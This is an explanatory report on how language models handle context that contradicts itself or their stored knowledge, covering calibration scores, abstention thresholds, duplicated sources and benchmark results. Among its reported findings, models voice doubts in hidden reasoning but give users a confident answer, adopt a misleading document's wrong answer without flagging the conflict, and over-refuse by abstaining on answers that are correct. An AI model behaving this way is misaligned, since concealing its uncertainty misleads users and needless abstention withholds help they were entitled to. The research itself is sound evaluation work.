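# How language models can state uncertainty when their context conflicts

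## What counts as a conflict, and what counts as stating uncertainty?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. When asked a question, it can answer from what it learned in training, which this report calls stored knowledge and researchers call parametric knowledge. It can also answer from its context, which is everything it receives along with the question, including documents, search results and the output of software tools. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to the question and the system places them in the context for the model to use in its answer. RAG gives a model access to information newer than its training data, but it also exposes the model to documents that contradict one another or its stored knowledge. Someone who sees only a single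 firm answer can't tell that this has happened.

Sources disagree about how many Carthusian monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a herbal liqueur. National Geographic reports three, each of whom knows only two-thirds of it, while National Catholic Register reports two in each generation and VinePair reports two. Suppose a RAG system retrieves all three pages. The model could give a plain answer: "Two monks know the recipe." It could add a hedge, which is wording that weakens a claim: "Probably two monks know the recipe." It could give a conflict report, which identifies the sources that disagree and what they disagree about: "National Catholic Register and VinePair give two monks, but National Geographic gives three, each with part of the recipe." Or it could abstain: "I don't know."

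Models usually give the plain answer unless asked for something else. A reader learns from the hedge that the claim is shaky but not why, and the system could have written the same "probably" if it had found only one poor page. The conflict report is the only one of these replies that the reader can check. The abstention leaves out useful information, since either number would satisfy a reader who only wanted to know whether a few monks or a whole monastery know the secret. A reply can also combine these forms, for instance by reporting the conflict and then giving "two" a 70% probability.

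Researchers do not agree on what a good conflict report should contain. The Chartreuse question comes from *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), a test set built from 253 contradictions in Wikipedia. Its graders mark a reply as correct if it gives both numbers, makes the contradiction plain and favours neither. A reply is partially correct if it gives only one number, or gives both but leans towards one, and incorrect if it blends the two as if both could hold. This scheme suits passages of equal standing. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a user unknowingly supplies a document containing an error. Under its scheme, the model should flag and correct the false claim, separate what the document says from what the model adds, and leave the reader able to verify the matter. Because the second scheme rewards taking a side and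 the first penalises it, a score for conflict reporting is hard to interpret without knowing which situation the graders had in mind.

### Two kinds of conflict, and missing evidence

The usual terms come from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey that describes three kinds of conflict. A context-memory conflict exists when the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge. An inter-context conflict, or conflict between sources, exists when items in the context contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict exists when a model gives different answers to differently phrased versions of the same question. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses this division for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools.

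The three Chartreuse pages form a conflict between sources. If the system had fetched only the page with three monks, and the model had learned "two" in training, the result would be a context-memory conflict. The context alone doesn't reveal this kind of conflict, so one has to question the model without documents first. Luo and colleagues did so. They sampled 150 exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept only those that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. After this check and an earlier screening for suitable questions, 86 remained. The same document may conflict with one model's stored knowledge and agree with another's, so results on context-memory conflict are always specific to a particular model and text.

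Readers can check whether sources conflict, though some conflicts are hard to spot. In one item from the set by Hou and colleagues, about the sinking of the liner Lusitania, one passage gives the number of survivors, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 dead. The contradiction appears only when the reader subtracts the deaths from the number aboard. Such implicit conflicts make up 36% of the set. Sources disagree for many reasons, including outdated information and differences of opinion. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), human annotators labelled search results by the type of disagreement.

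Evidence is missing, rather than conflicting, when nothing in the context answers the question. For example, the system may have fetched a page about how the distillery bottles Chartreuse that never mentions who knows the recipe. The model can fall back on stored knowledge or abstain, but it can also take an answer from the page anyway. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, observed this in Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering model that reads up to 100 passages at once. For 11% of their test questions from Natural Questions, no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. In 82.9% of those cases, the model still copied an answer from the passages, which was necessarily wrong. They also edited passages so that they no longer supported any answer, for example by changing "won" to "did not win". Even when they edited every sentence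 containing the answer, the model returned the old answer 71% of the time.

Missing evidence and conflicting evidence call for different remedies. When evidence is missing, another search may well settle the question, but when sources conflict, it may only add more evidence to each side. A bare "I don't know" fits both cases, which is a reason for caution about tests that count abstentions. A model that abstains whenever its context is empty may still be unable to recognise a contradiction.

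### Confidence in words and in numbers

Verbal confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer, such as "90%" or "medium confidence". Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate for the next token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a number for the whole answer.

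That number measures uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. If a model gives "two" a probability of 0.45 and "only two" a probability of 0.40, each answer looks doubtful, although the model has put a total of 0.85 on there being two monks. One way to avoid this is to append a true-or-false question to the finished answer and use the probability of "True". Verbal confidence also avoids the problem, and it needs no access to the model's internals, but whether the number the model writes is related to its accuracy has to be measured separately.

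Hedges express confidence in words rather than numbers, and people do not always rank them in the order one would expect. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses sixteen permitted phrases, from "certain" through "chances are about even" to "impossible". But in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64% of the time when it began "I believe it's", though most speakers would probably consider the second phrase weaker. Nobody relied on the answer when it began "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's".

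A hedge is informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) tested this by teaching GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to add weakening phrases when its token probabilities were low. Answers with these phrases were right 74% of the time, compared with 83% for answers without them, so the phrases carried some information. Phrases that strengthen a claim carried none, since accuracy was 79% with or without them.

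Stated confidence can also be compared with either the model's internal confidence or the facts. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a reply faithful if the firmness of each assertion matches the model's internal confidence in it. Calibration compares confidence with the facts. When a calibrated model gives answers 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are right. A model that firmly asserts falsehoods in which it has high internal confidence is faithful but badly calibrated.

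### Four scores and one small example

Let a model give $n$ answers, with confidence $p_i$ on answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $K$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size $n_k$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_k-\text{mean confidence}_k\right|$$

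Lin and colleagues use a variant in which every group holds the same number of answers. The Brier score skips the grouping and takes the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a right answer, drawn at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. If $W$ is the number of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and $T$ the number of ties, then

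$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{W+\frac{1}{2}T}{n_{\text{right}}\times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last measure applies when the model abstains below some cutoff $t$. If $n_t$ answers have confidence of at least $t$, and $r_t$ of these are right, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_t}{n},\qquad \text{selective accuracy}=\frac{r_t}{n_t}$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, writes "90%" on every answer and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. The six right answers each contribute $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ to the Brier score and the four wrong ones each contribute $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. All 24 right-wrong pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. If the model had written "60%" on all ten, ECE would fall to 0, but the reader still couldn't tell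 which six answers were right. The table adds two more ways of spreading confidence over ten answers of which six are right.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | What a cutoff can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Nothing: 60% accuracy at full coverage |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | Nothing: 60% accuracy at full coverage |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 80% accuracy at 50% coverage |
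| 99% on the six right, 98% on the four wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 100% accuracy at 60% coverage |

The percentages in the last row would work very well for deciding when to abstain, but they would badly mislead a person reading them. In the third row, a model that abstains on the five weaker answers withholds two correct ones. This is called over-refusal, and selective accuracy alone does not reveal it.

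If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is smallest exactly at $p=q$. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which ECE is not. A model can bring its ECE to zero by stating its average accuracy for every answer, as in the second row, but it can still improve its Brier score by distinguishing answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

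None of these scores applies to a conflict report that contains no probability. For example, "Two pages give two monks and one gives three" has no $p_i$, so someone has to grade its content, as Hou and colleagues did.

### Origins

Researchers also have to decide which answer counts as correct. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, the 2021 paper by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues that first drew wide attention to context-memory conflict, uses the document's answer. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. When one altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the model still answered Germany, and they counted this as an error. Their memorization ratio is $p_o/(p_o+p_s)$, where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives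 the substitute. In versions of the language model T5, the ratio on questions from training rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Further training on altered passages cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% in one of their models.

That choice made sense for the problem they had in mind, which was models that ignore up-to-date documents. It is a poor way to handle misinformation, because it trains a model to repeat whatever it reads. Their answer key would also count 90% confidence in "Germany" against a model, while that of Luo and colleagues would count it in the model's favor. The results of Longpre and colleagues on confidence were mildly encouraging. The model was more confident with the original passage than with the altered one 74% of the time on training questions and 64% of the time on questions with unfamiliar answers, where 50%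 would mean no systematic reaction. They suggested that a system could use this difference to abstain on many conflicts, but noted that abstaining only replaces wrong answers with no answers.

A language model can learn to state its confidence as a meaningful percentage. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, training it further on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem came with GPT-3's own answer and, as the confidence to imitate, its measured accuracy on problems of that type. On new problems with several valid answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), its written percentages had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), against 0.37 for the token probabilities of its answers and 0.34 for a single constant number. On multiplication and division, the percentages scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities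 (0.104), so their advantage depended on the type of problem. The experiment used arithmetic without documents, so it doesn't show whether the result carries over to conflicting sources.

Later in 2022, Chen and colleagues studied the two subjects together. They altered the answer in only some of the retrieved passages, to create conflicts between sources, and checked whether the model's token-probability confidence in the correct answer dropped. On Natural Questions, it dropped in 48% of cases when they altered a quarter of the passages containing the answer and in 52% when they altered all of them, so confidence depended little on how much of the evidence had changed. They then trained a calibrator, a small separate model that decides whether the main model should answer or abstain. A calibrator trained on randomly substituted names made the right decision 98.6% of the time on conflicts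 of that kind, but only 13.6% of the time on conflicts that arose because a question had two valid readings. Training on three kinds of conflict together raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions to 54.5%, still far below the 87.9% of a calibrator trained on ambiguous questions alone.

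## When is stating uncertainty better than choosing an answer?

Whether a model should answer depends on how likely its best answer is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p-(1-p)L$$

The model should answer only when this is more than the 0 points for abstaining, which means

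$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 0 for $L=0$, 0.5 for $L=1$, 0.75 for $L=3$ and 0.9 for $L=9$. $L$ can be low when someone asks about Chartreuse out of curiosity, because a wrong answer does little harm, but not when someone asks about the dose of a drug.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the threshold in test questions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because it would lose $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. This is the same rule solved for $L$. (They print a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but their formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers, but tests of language models rarely do. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.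 When $L=0$, a model can only lose points by abstaining when its sources conflict. Some researchers also base training rewards on the threshold, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026).

A model has some confidence threshold for answering even if nobody states one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That threshold corresponds to $L\approx0.63$, as if the penalty for a wrong answer were smaller than the reward for a right one.

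### Weighing sources against stored knowledge

The harder part is finding $p$ when the evidence conflicts. Take a question with only two possible answers, A and B. From stored knowledge, the model gives A a probability of 0.7. One source gives B, and it is right 90% of the time on such questions. Another gives A and is right 60% of the time. Assume that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one place makes a mistake elsewhere no more likely. Bayes' rule then multiplies the starting odds by one factor per source, which is the chance of seeing its answer if B is true divided by the chance of seeing it if A is true:

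$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)}=\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\frac{18}{7}$$

Odds of 18 to 7 give B a probability of 18/25, or 0.72. At $L=1$ the model should answer B, which earns 0.44 points on average. At $L=3$ the same answer would lose 0.12 points on average, so the model should abstain. A simple vote would have picked A, because the stored knowledge and one of the two sources support it.

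The result depends heavily on the reliabilities, which a real system has to estimate. If the better source is right 92% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that B is correct rises to 0.77, and B is worth giving even at $L=3$. If the source is right only 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.53, and B is barely worth giving at $L=1$.

### Copies counted as confirmation

The independence of sources matters as much as their reliability. If A again starts at 0.7 and a single source of reliability 0.6 gives B, the odds for A fall from 7:3 to 14:9, a probability of 0.61. If the search returns three pages with this claim, but two are copies of the first, A should stay at 0.61 because the copies add no evidence. A model that counts the pages as three independent sources lowers A to 0.41 and switches to B. With five such pages, the same mistake would push B past the threshold for $L=3$,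 and with eight, past the threshold for $L=9$.

Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, matched 18.9% of 200,000 English articles to a near-copy at another outlet. They then asked models to judge 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. The note did work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 76% of the claims without it and none with it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 80 claims when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. Software can't be relied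 on to supply such notes, since a text-similarity detector failed to link any of 200 articles to their rewrites by a language model.

Most real cases lie between copies and independent reports. For example, two journalists may attend the same press conference and make separate mistakes in their notes. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get if each is right 65% of the time. The last column of the table applies these weights to the example above, with A starting at 0.7 and all three reports giving B.

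| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Even a modest correlation removes almost half the value of the three reports. But counting each source only once discounts the reports too much unless they are true copies. Shao and colleagues gave four models this instruction, along with the exact reliabilities and correlations. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct probabilities almost perfectly when the reports were independent. With it, they followed it exactly and their probabilities became less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

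Stored knowledge may not be independent of the sources either. If the model was trained on the same web page that the search returns, their agreement is one piece of evidence counted twice. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most dangerous error as a wrong answer that is already plausible to the model, because the model adopts it more readily than an arbitrary wrong answer.

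### Four cases

A model's stored answer and its source can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), a test in which a software tool returns a correct or an incorrect answer, specifies a reply for each case. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often each case arises. They ran four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 69,000 questions each, with and without a document, and checked both answers.

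| Stored answer | Source | Reply it calls for | Share of questions, by model and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer | 3.6–39.0% |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the stored answer | 4.1–32.7% |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the source | 10.3–59.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both, point out the conflict and abstain | 18.0–56.7% |

These shares mean that a system that can only choose between its memory and the document has no good option on a large part of these tests. The datasets are full of deliberately altered documents, so the shares don't measure how common each case is in ordinary use.

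Graders can use the grid because they know the correct answer, but the model sees only whether the two answers agree. Agreement is good evidence if the errors are independent. For example, if the model's memory gives A a probability of 0.7 and a source with reliability 0.9 also gives A, the probability of A rises to 0.95, which is enough to answer even at $L=9$. But the two answers can also agree when both are wrong. When they differ on a question with a single correct answer, at most one is right, and the model has to estimate which. Whether to mention the disagreement is a separate choice, and the annotators who checked the target replies for Varlamov and colleagues generally preferred replies that mentioned it.

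### Why the sources disagree

The grid assumes that each question has one right answer. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan and colleagues drop this assumption and argue that the reply should depend on why the sources disagree. They ran 458 questions through Google Search and had expert annotators sort the results. For 161 questions the results agreed, and the reply should give the answer without hedging. The other 297 fell into four types.

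Answers are complementary (115 cases) if one person could accept all of them at once. For example, the question "Who has the biggest airport?" has two correct answers, because King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area and Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta handles the most passengers. The reply should give both and explain the measure each one uses, without presenting them as a dispute, because they don't conflict. With conflicting opinions or research (115 cases), nobody could consistently accept every source. Some pages recommend fasting to people with diabetes, for instance, and others warn them against it. The reader needs to know about the dispute, so the reply should describe the positions neutrally.

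Outdated information (62 cases) was usually correct at one time. One page lists 258 visitors to the International Space Station as of May 2022, and another lists 279 as of March 2024. The reply should give the newer figure and may mention the older one with its date, but saying that sources disagree would make a simple count sound controversial. When the conflict comes from misinformation (5 cases), the reply should ignore the incorrect source. One page gave the release date of season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* as May 30, 2017, when the last episode aired, but the season began on April 4. Cattan and colleagues count a reply that gives both dates as a failure, even though it includes the correct one.

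They suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines push unreliable pages down. They also picked the questions from existing datasets, so the counts are weak evidence of what ordinary users encounter. It is also debatable what counts as misinformation rather than a dispute. Their prompt's example of misinformation is a page that names Tel Aviv instead of Jerusalem as the capital of Israel, but governments take different positions on that question.

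To act on these distinctions, a system has to recognise the type of conflict itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model Cattan and colleagues tested, did so in 65.3% of cases. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran it on 406 of the questions and measured 61.3%. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, and always choosing "no conflict" would score 35%. They also tested eleven decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Removing the publication dates made no significant difference to any of the twelve systems they tested this way, so the models seem to recognise outdated pages from their wording and figures.

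Detecting misinformation was the main weakness. Since only four of the 406 questions involved it, Khatri and colleagues created more examples by rewriting one page in each of 96 sets of agreeing results to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation, up from 3% before the change. It labelled 28% of the altered sets "no conflict".

Knowing the type of conflict helps a model write a suitable reply. When Cattan and colleagues supplied the annotators' label, the share of replies that met their criteria rose by about 24 percentage points on average over six model configurations. With labels that the models predicted themselves, the gain was about 9 points. Khatri and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer. Predicted labels raised the share of suitable replies from 87.9% to 91.6% under one automated grader, but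 under another the share went from 91.1% to 89.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Correct labels produced a clear gain under both graders. The scheme therefore describes good replies well, but systems don't yet recognise the types well enough to guarantee one. *ConflictRAG* (2026) nevertheless describes a pipeline that depends on this step, classifying conflicts as factual, temporal or matters of opinion before trying to resolve them.

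### Which rule should a model follow?

The simplest single rule is to fall back on stored knowledge whenever the context contradicts that knowledge or contradicts itself, as the fine-tuning method NOVA does. This works well on well-known facts and badly on others. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 80.8% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from memory, but only 57.1% when it read a document that might contain an error. On ConflictBank, a set of synthetic factual conflicts, it answered 23.5% correctly from memory and 69.4% with a document. The rule also necessarily fails on facts that have changed since training, such as the number of visitors to the space station.

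Models are poor judges of reliability, so they can't be counted on to follow the better source, even though doing so leads to B, the likelier answer, in the worked example. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a prompt with the instruction to "explicitly prioritize the more reliable information" when the context conflicts with well-established knowledge. But Varlamov and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they mostly followed a tool whether or not it was correct. When the tool was right and their stored answer was wrong, the models followed the tool 86% to 93% of the time. When the tool was wrong and their stored answer was right, they kept the right answer only 6.5% to 17.1% of the time.

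Evidence is mixed on whether models take a source's credibility into account. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but that merely repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. According to the summary in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), Wan and colleagues found that models chose between real web pages mainly by relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility. Schuster and colleagues used invented sources of clearly different kinds, which may make credibility easier to detect than on a web page. Even a model that judged sources perfectly would need a further rule for high stakes, because the better source in the worked example still leaves B with a 28% chance of being wrong.

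Reporting both sides is the right reply to a real dispute. When one claim is plainly wrong, though, it creates false balance, the impression that both claims are comparably well supported. Suppose stored knowledge gives A a probability of 0.7, a source with reliability 0.99 also gives A, and a source with reliability 0.6 gives B. The probability of A is then above 0.99. "Sources disagree on whether it is A or B" would be literally true, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean even odds. The Prison Break reply with two dates has this fault. Models also make the opposite mistake. Cattan and colleagues examined 40 unsuitable replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it often gave only one view, or leaned heavily towards it, on disputed questions, and often hedged unnecessarily on questions with a clear or merely updated answer.

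Always abstaining is the safest rule but the least useful. It scores 0 at every $L$, and in the worked example it gives up 0.44 points at $L=1$. It also doesn't help someone who asks about fasting and diabetes, where an honest answer would describe the disagreement. Abstaining is right when neither the stored answer nor any source is likely enough to be correct, and even then it helps to explain why.

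A small change to the scoring shows how these replies relate. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and a conflict report fits none of them. Suppose it is worth $v$ points to the reader. The model should then give a plain answer only if

$$p>\frac{L+v}{1+L}$$

and otherwise report the conflict, as long as $v$ is positive. With $v=0.3$, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.65 at $L=1$ and from 0.75 to 0.825 at $L=3$. In the worked example, with B at 0.72, the model should still answer at $L=1$, but at $L=3$ it should report the conflict instead of abstaining. A report that leaves the reader better informed always beats "I don't know".

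$v$ depends on the type of conflict. It is high for disputed research, where describing the disagreement is the correct answer, and can be negative for misinformation, where an even-handed report spreads the false claim. A system that can't distinguish these cases can reduce the harm by saying which answer the evidence favours, how strongly, and what the evidence against it is: "Season 5 began on April 4, 2017. One page gives May 30, but that was the date of the last episode." Cattan and colleagues would have the model disregard the mistaken page, while the grading scheme of Luo and colleagues rewards flagging and correcting it. The correction is more useful to a reader who may see the wrong date again elsewhere.

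## What do models do when nobody tells them to watch for conflict?

When documents disagree, most models give one of the answers and don't mention the others. Kurfalı (2026) calls this conflict blindness and distinguishes it from hallucination, where the answer has no support in the context. A conflict-blind answer is supported by one part of the context and contradicted by another. This error is harder to catch because a reader who checks the answer against its source will find it there.

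### Three answers in one text

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) adapted a common test in which researchers hide one fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and ask a model to find it. They hid three incompatible statements instead. For example, a text of up to 5,000 words from Wikipedia might say in one place that the capital of Xaltruvia is Dralveth, in another that it is Fyrundell, and in a third that it is Zequarith. The names are invented, so no answer is correct and the models can't rely on stored knowledge. They varied the order, placement and number of repetitions of the statements to produce about 1,760 texts for each model. The prompt consisted of the text, the question and the word "Answer:", with no hint that the text might contradict itself.

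Across ten models, 82.6% of replies gave a single name, 14.2% gave more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B gave a single name 98.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5 32B did so 64.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten. The models therefore acknowledged the conflict in at most about 17% of replies. The true share is probably lower, because a reply can list two names without saying that the text contradicts itself, and some refusals may only have said that the information was missing.

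Two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, behaved quite differently. In a pilot with 50 texts, they consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one answer. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test them further, partly because their behaviour was consistent and partly to save money. The study's averages therefore describe open models of up to 70 billion parameters and two small commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, rather than the strongest models of the time.

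### How much of the silence comes from short answers?

A follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), tested twelve models on collections of news articles that contained two incompatible statements. For example, one article names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band called Cinderfax, and another names a John with a different surname. Each collection was about 1,000 to 25,000 words long and used one or two of five languages. At each length, every model answered 3,000 questions about collections with a conflict.

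The prompt ended with the sentence "Answer with only the full name." With this instruction, the models almost never gave both names. On the shortest bilingual collections, GPT-5-mini did so most often, in 23 of 2,400 replies, and GPT-5.2 never did. But a model that follows the instruction exactly can't report a conflict, so the instruction explains part of this result. Östling and Kurfalı repeated some of the tests without the sentence to measure how much. The table shows how many of the 3,000 replies gave both names.

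| Model and length of the collection | Told to give only the name | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 (37%) |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 (12%) |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 (0.4%) |

The instruction clearly caused much of GPT-5.2's silence. Without it, the model still gave only one name in 63% of replies, even though it had just two contradictory statements to find in about 1,000 words. GPT-5-nano rarely gave both names in the short collections and hardly ever in the long ones. Östling and Kurfalı ran all reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer, at their lowest effort level, and they caution that the results may not hold at the highest.

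GPT-5.2 did worse on the news articles than the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did in the pilot, but the two tests aren't comparable. The pilot used three rival answers, some repeated, while each fact in the news articles appears once and in passing, for instance in a sentence about the singer's opinion of an album cover. Conflicts like those in the articles are easier to overlook and probably more common outside experiments.

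Östling and Kurfalı reasonably defend the name-only instruction as typical of information retrieval, where the user wants only the name. When a program asks a model to fill in one field of a database, the model has no room to report that the sources disagree, and whoever reads the database later won't learn of the conflict. In that case, the omission is at least partly a fault in the design of the output format, and a better model would not necessarily fix it.

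Scoring rules can also determine the result in advance. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), a test of agents, instructs its automated grader to count a bare name or number as no acknowledgment "by construction". The grader also rejects "I don't know" unless the reply names a specific disagreement or alternative, whereas Kurfalı and Östling counted such replies separately, as refusals. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the comparison system returns only a short answer, so every wrong answer it gives counts as one without a warning. The paper's proposed system reports what is in the context, what is in the model's memory and whether the two conflict. It reported a conflict for 49.7% of the remaining wrong answers from a Qwen model and 38.3% of those from a Llama model. It also reported a conflict on 12.7% and 14.2% of questions, respectively, where the context was right. Some of those reports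 may be accurate, because a correct document can contradict a mistaken memory.

Multiple-choice tests restrict the reply even more, but researchers can add an option to abstain. Schuster and colleagues did this when they showed each of their 13 open models two tables about the same invented entity, such as a person or organisation. The tables differed in one value, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values or answer "Can't be answered". The third option was correct because the tables were equally plausible and came without sources. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave that option an average probability above one half (59.4%). Two versions of OLMo 2 gave it 0.2%.

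Schuster and colleagues then attributed each table to a source, such as a government agency or a social media user. This changed the probability of abstaining by 3 percentage points or less for nine of the 13 models. The probability rose from 46.2% to 55.9% in Qwen2.5 14B and fell from 59.4% to 45.8% in Qwen2.5 32B. With sources attached, abstaining is no longer clearly the right choice, because a reader might reasonably trust the agency over the social media user. The result without sources is therefore more informative, and it shows that most of these models choose an answer even when they have no basis for it and could abstain.

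Longer answers don't solve the problem by themselves either. *ConflictScore* (2026) splits a reply into individual claims and checks each one against all the documents. If the documents contain conflicting evidence on four of six claims, the share of contested claims is 0.67. The paper reports that models often make overconfident statements despite clear contradictions, and that prompts asking for balance reduce this but don't eliminate it.

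### What newer models notice and what they report

Luo and colleagues gave five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) multiple-choice questions, each with a document that argued for a wrong answer. The prompts asked for two to four sentences of justification before the final choice. All five models could give the right answers from memory, but they pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their justifications. GPT-5.4 did so most often, well ahead of the other four.

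These figures cover the questions that Luo and colleagues wrote documents for, as well as two older test sets. One is ConflictQA, from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues. The other is FaithEval, a 2025 test of whether models stay faithful to their context. The models adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, where the false claims are often obvious. They were most easily misled on psychology questions, where they also flagged the conflict least often. In MemToC, which tested smaller models, none of 120 labelled responses mentioned the disagreement between the tool and the model's stored answer.

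Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justification. Chat interfaces often hide the reasoning, so a user would see a confident answer but not the doubts that came before it. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning. In all five models, replies that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Most of the replies that flagged the conflict but still followed the document came from the Gemini and Qwen models.

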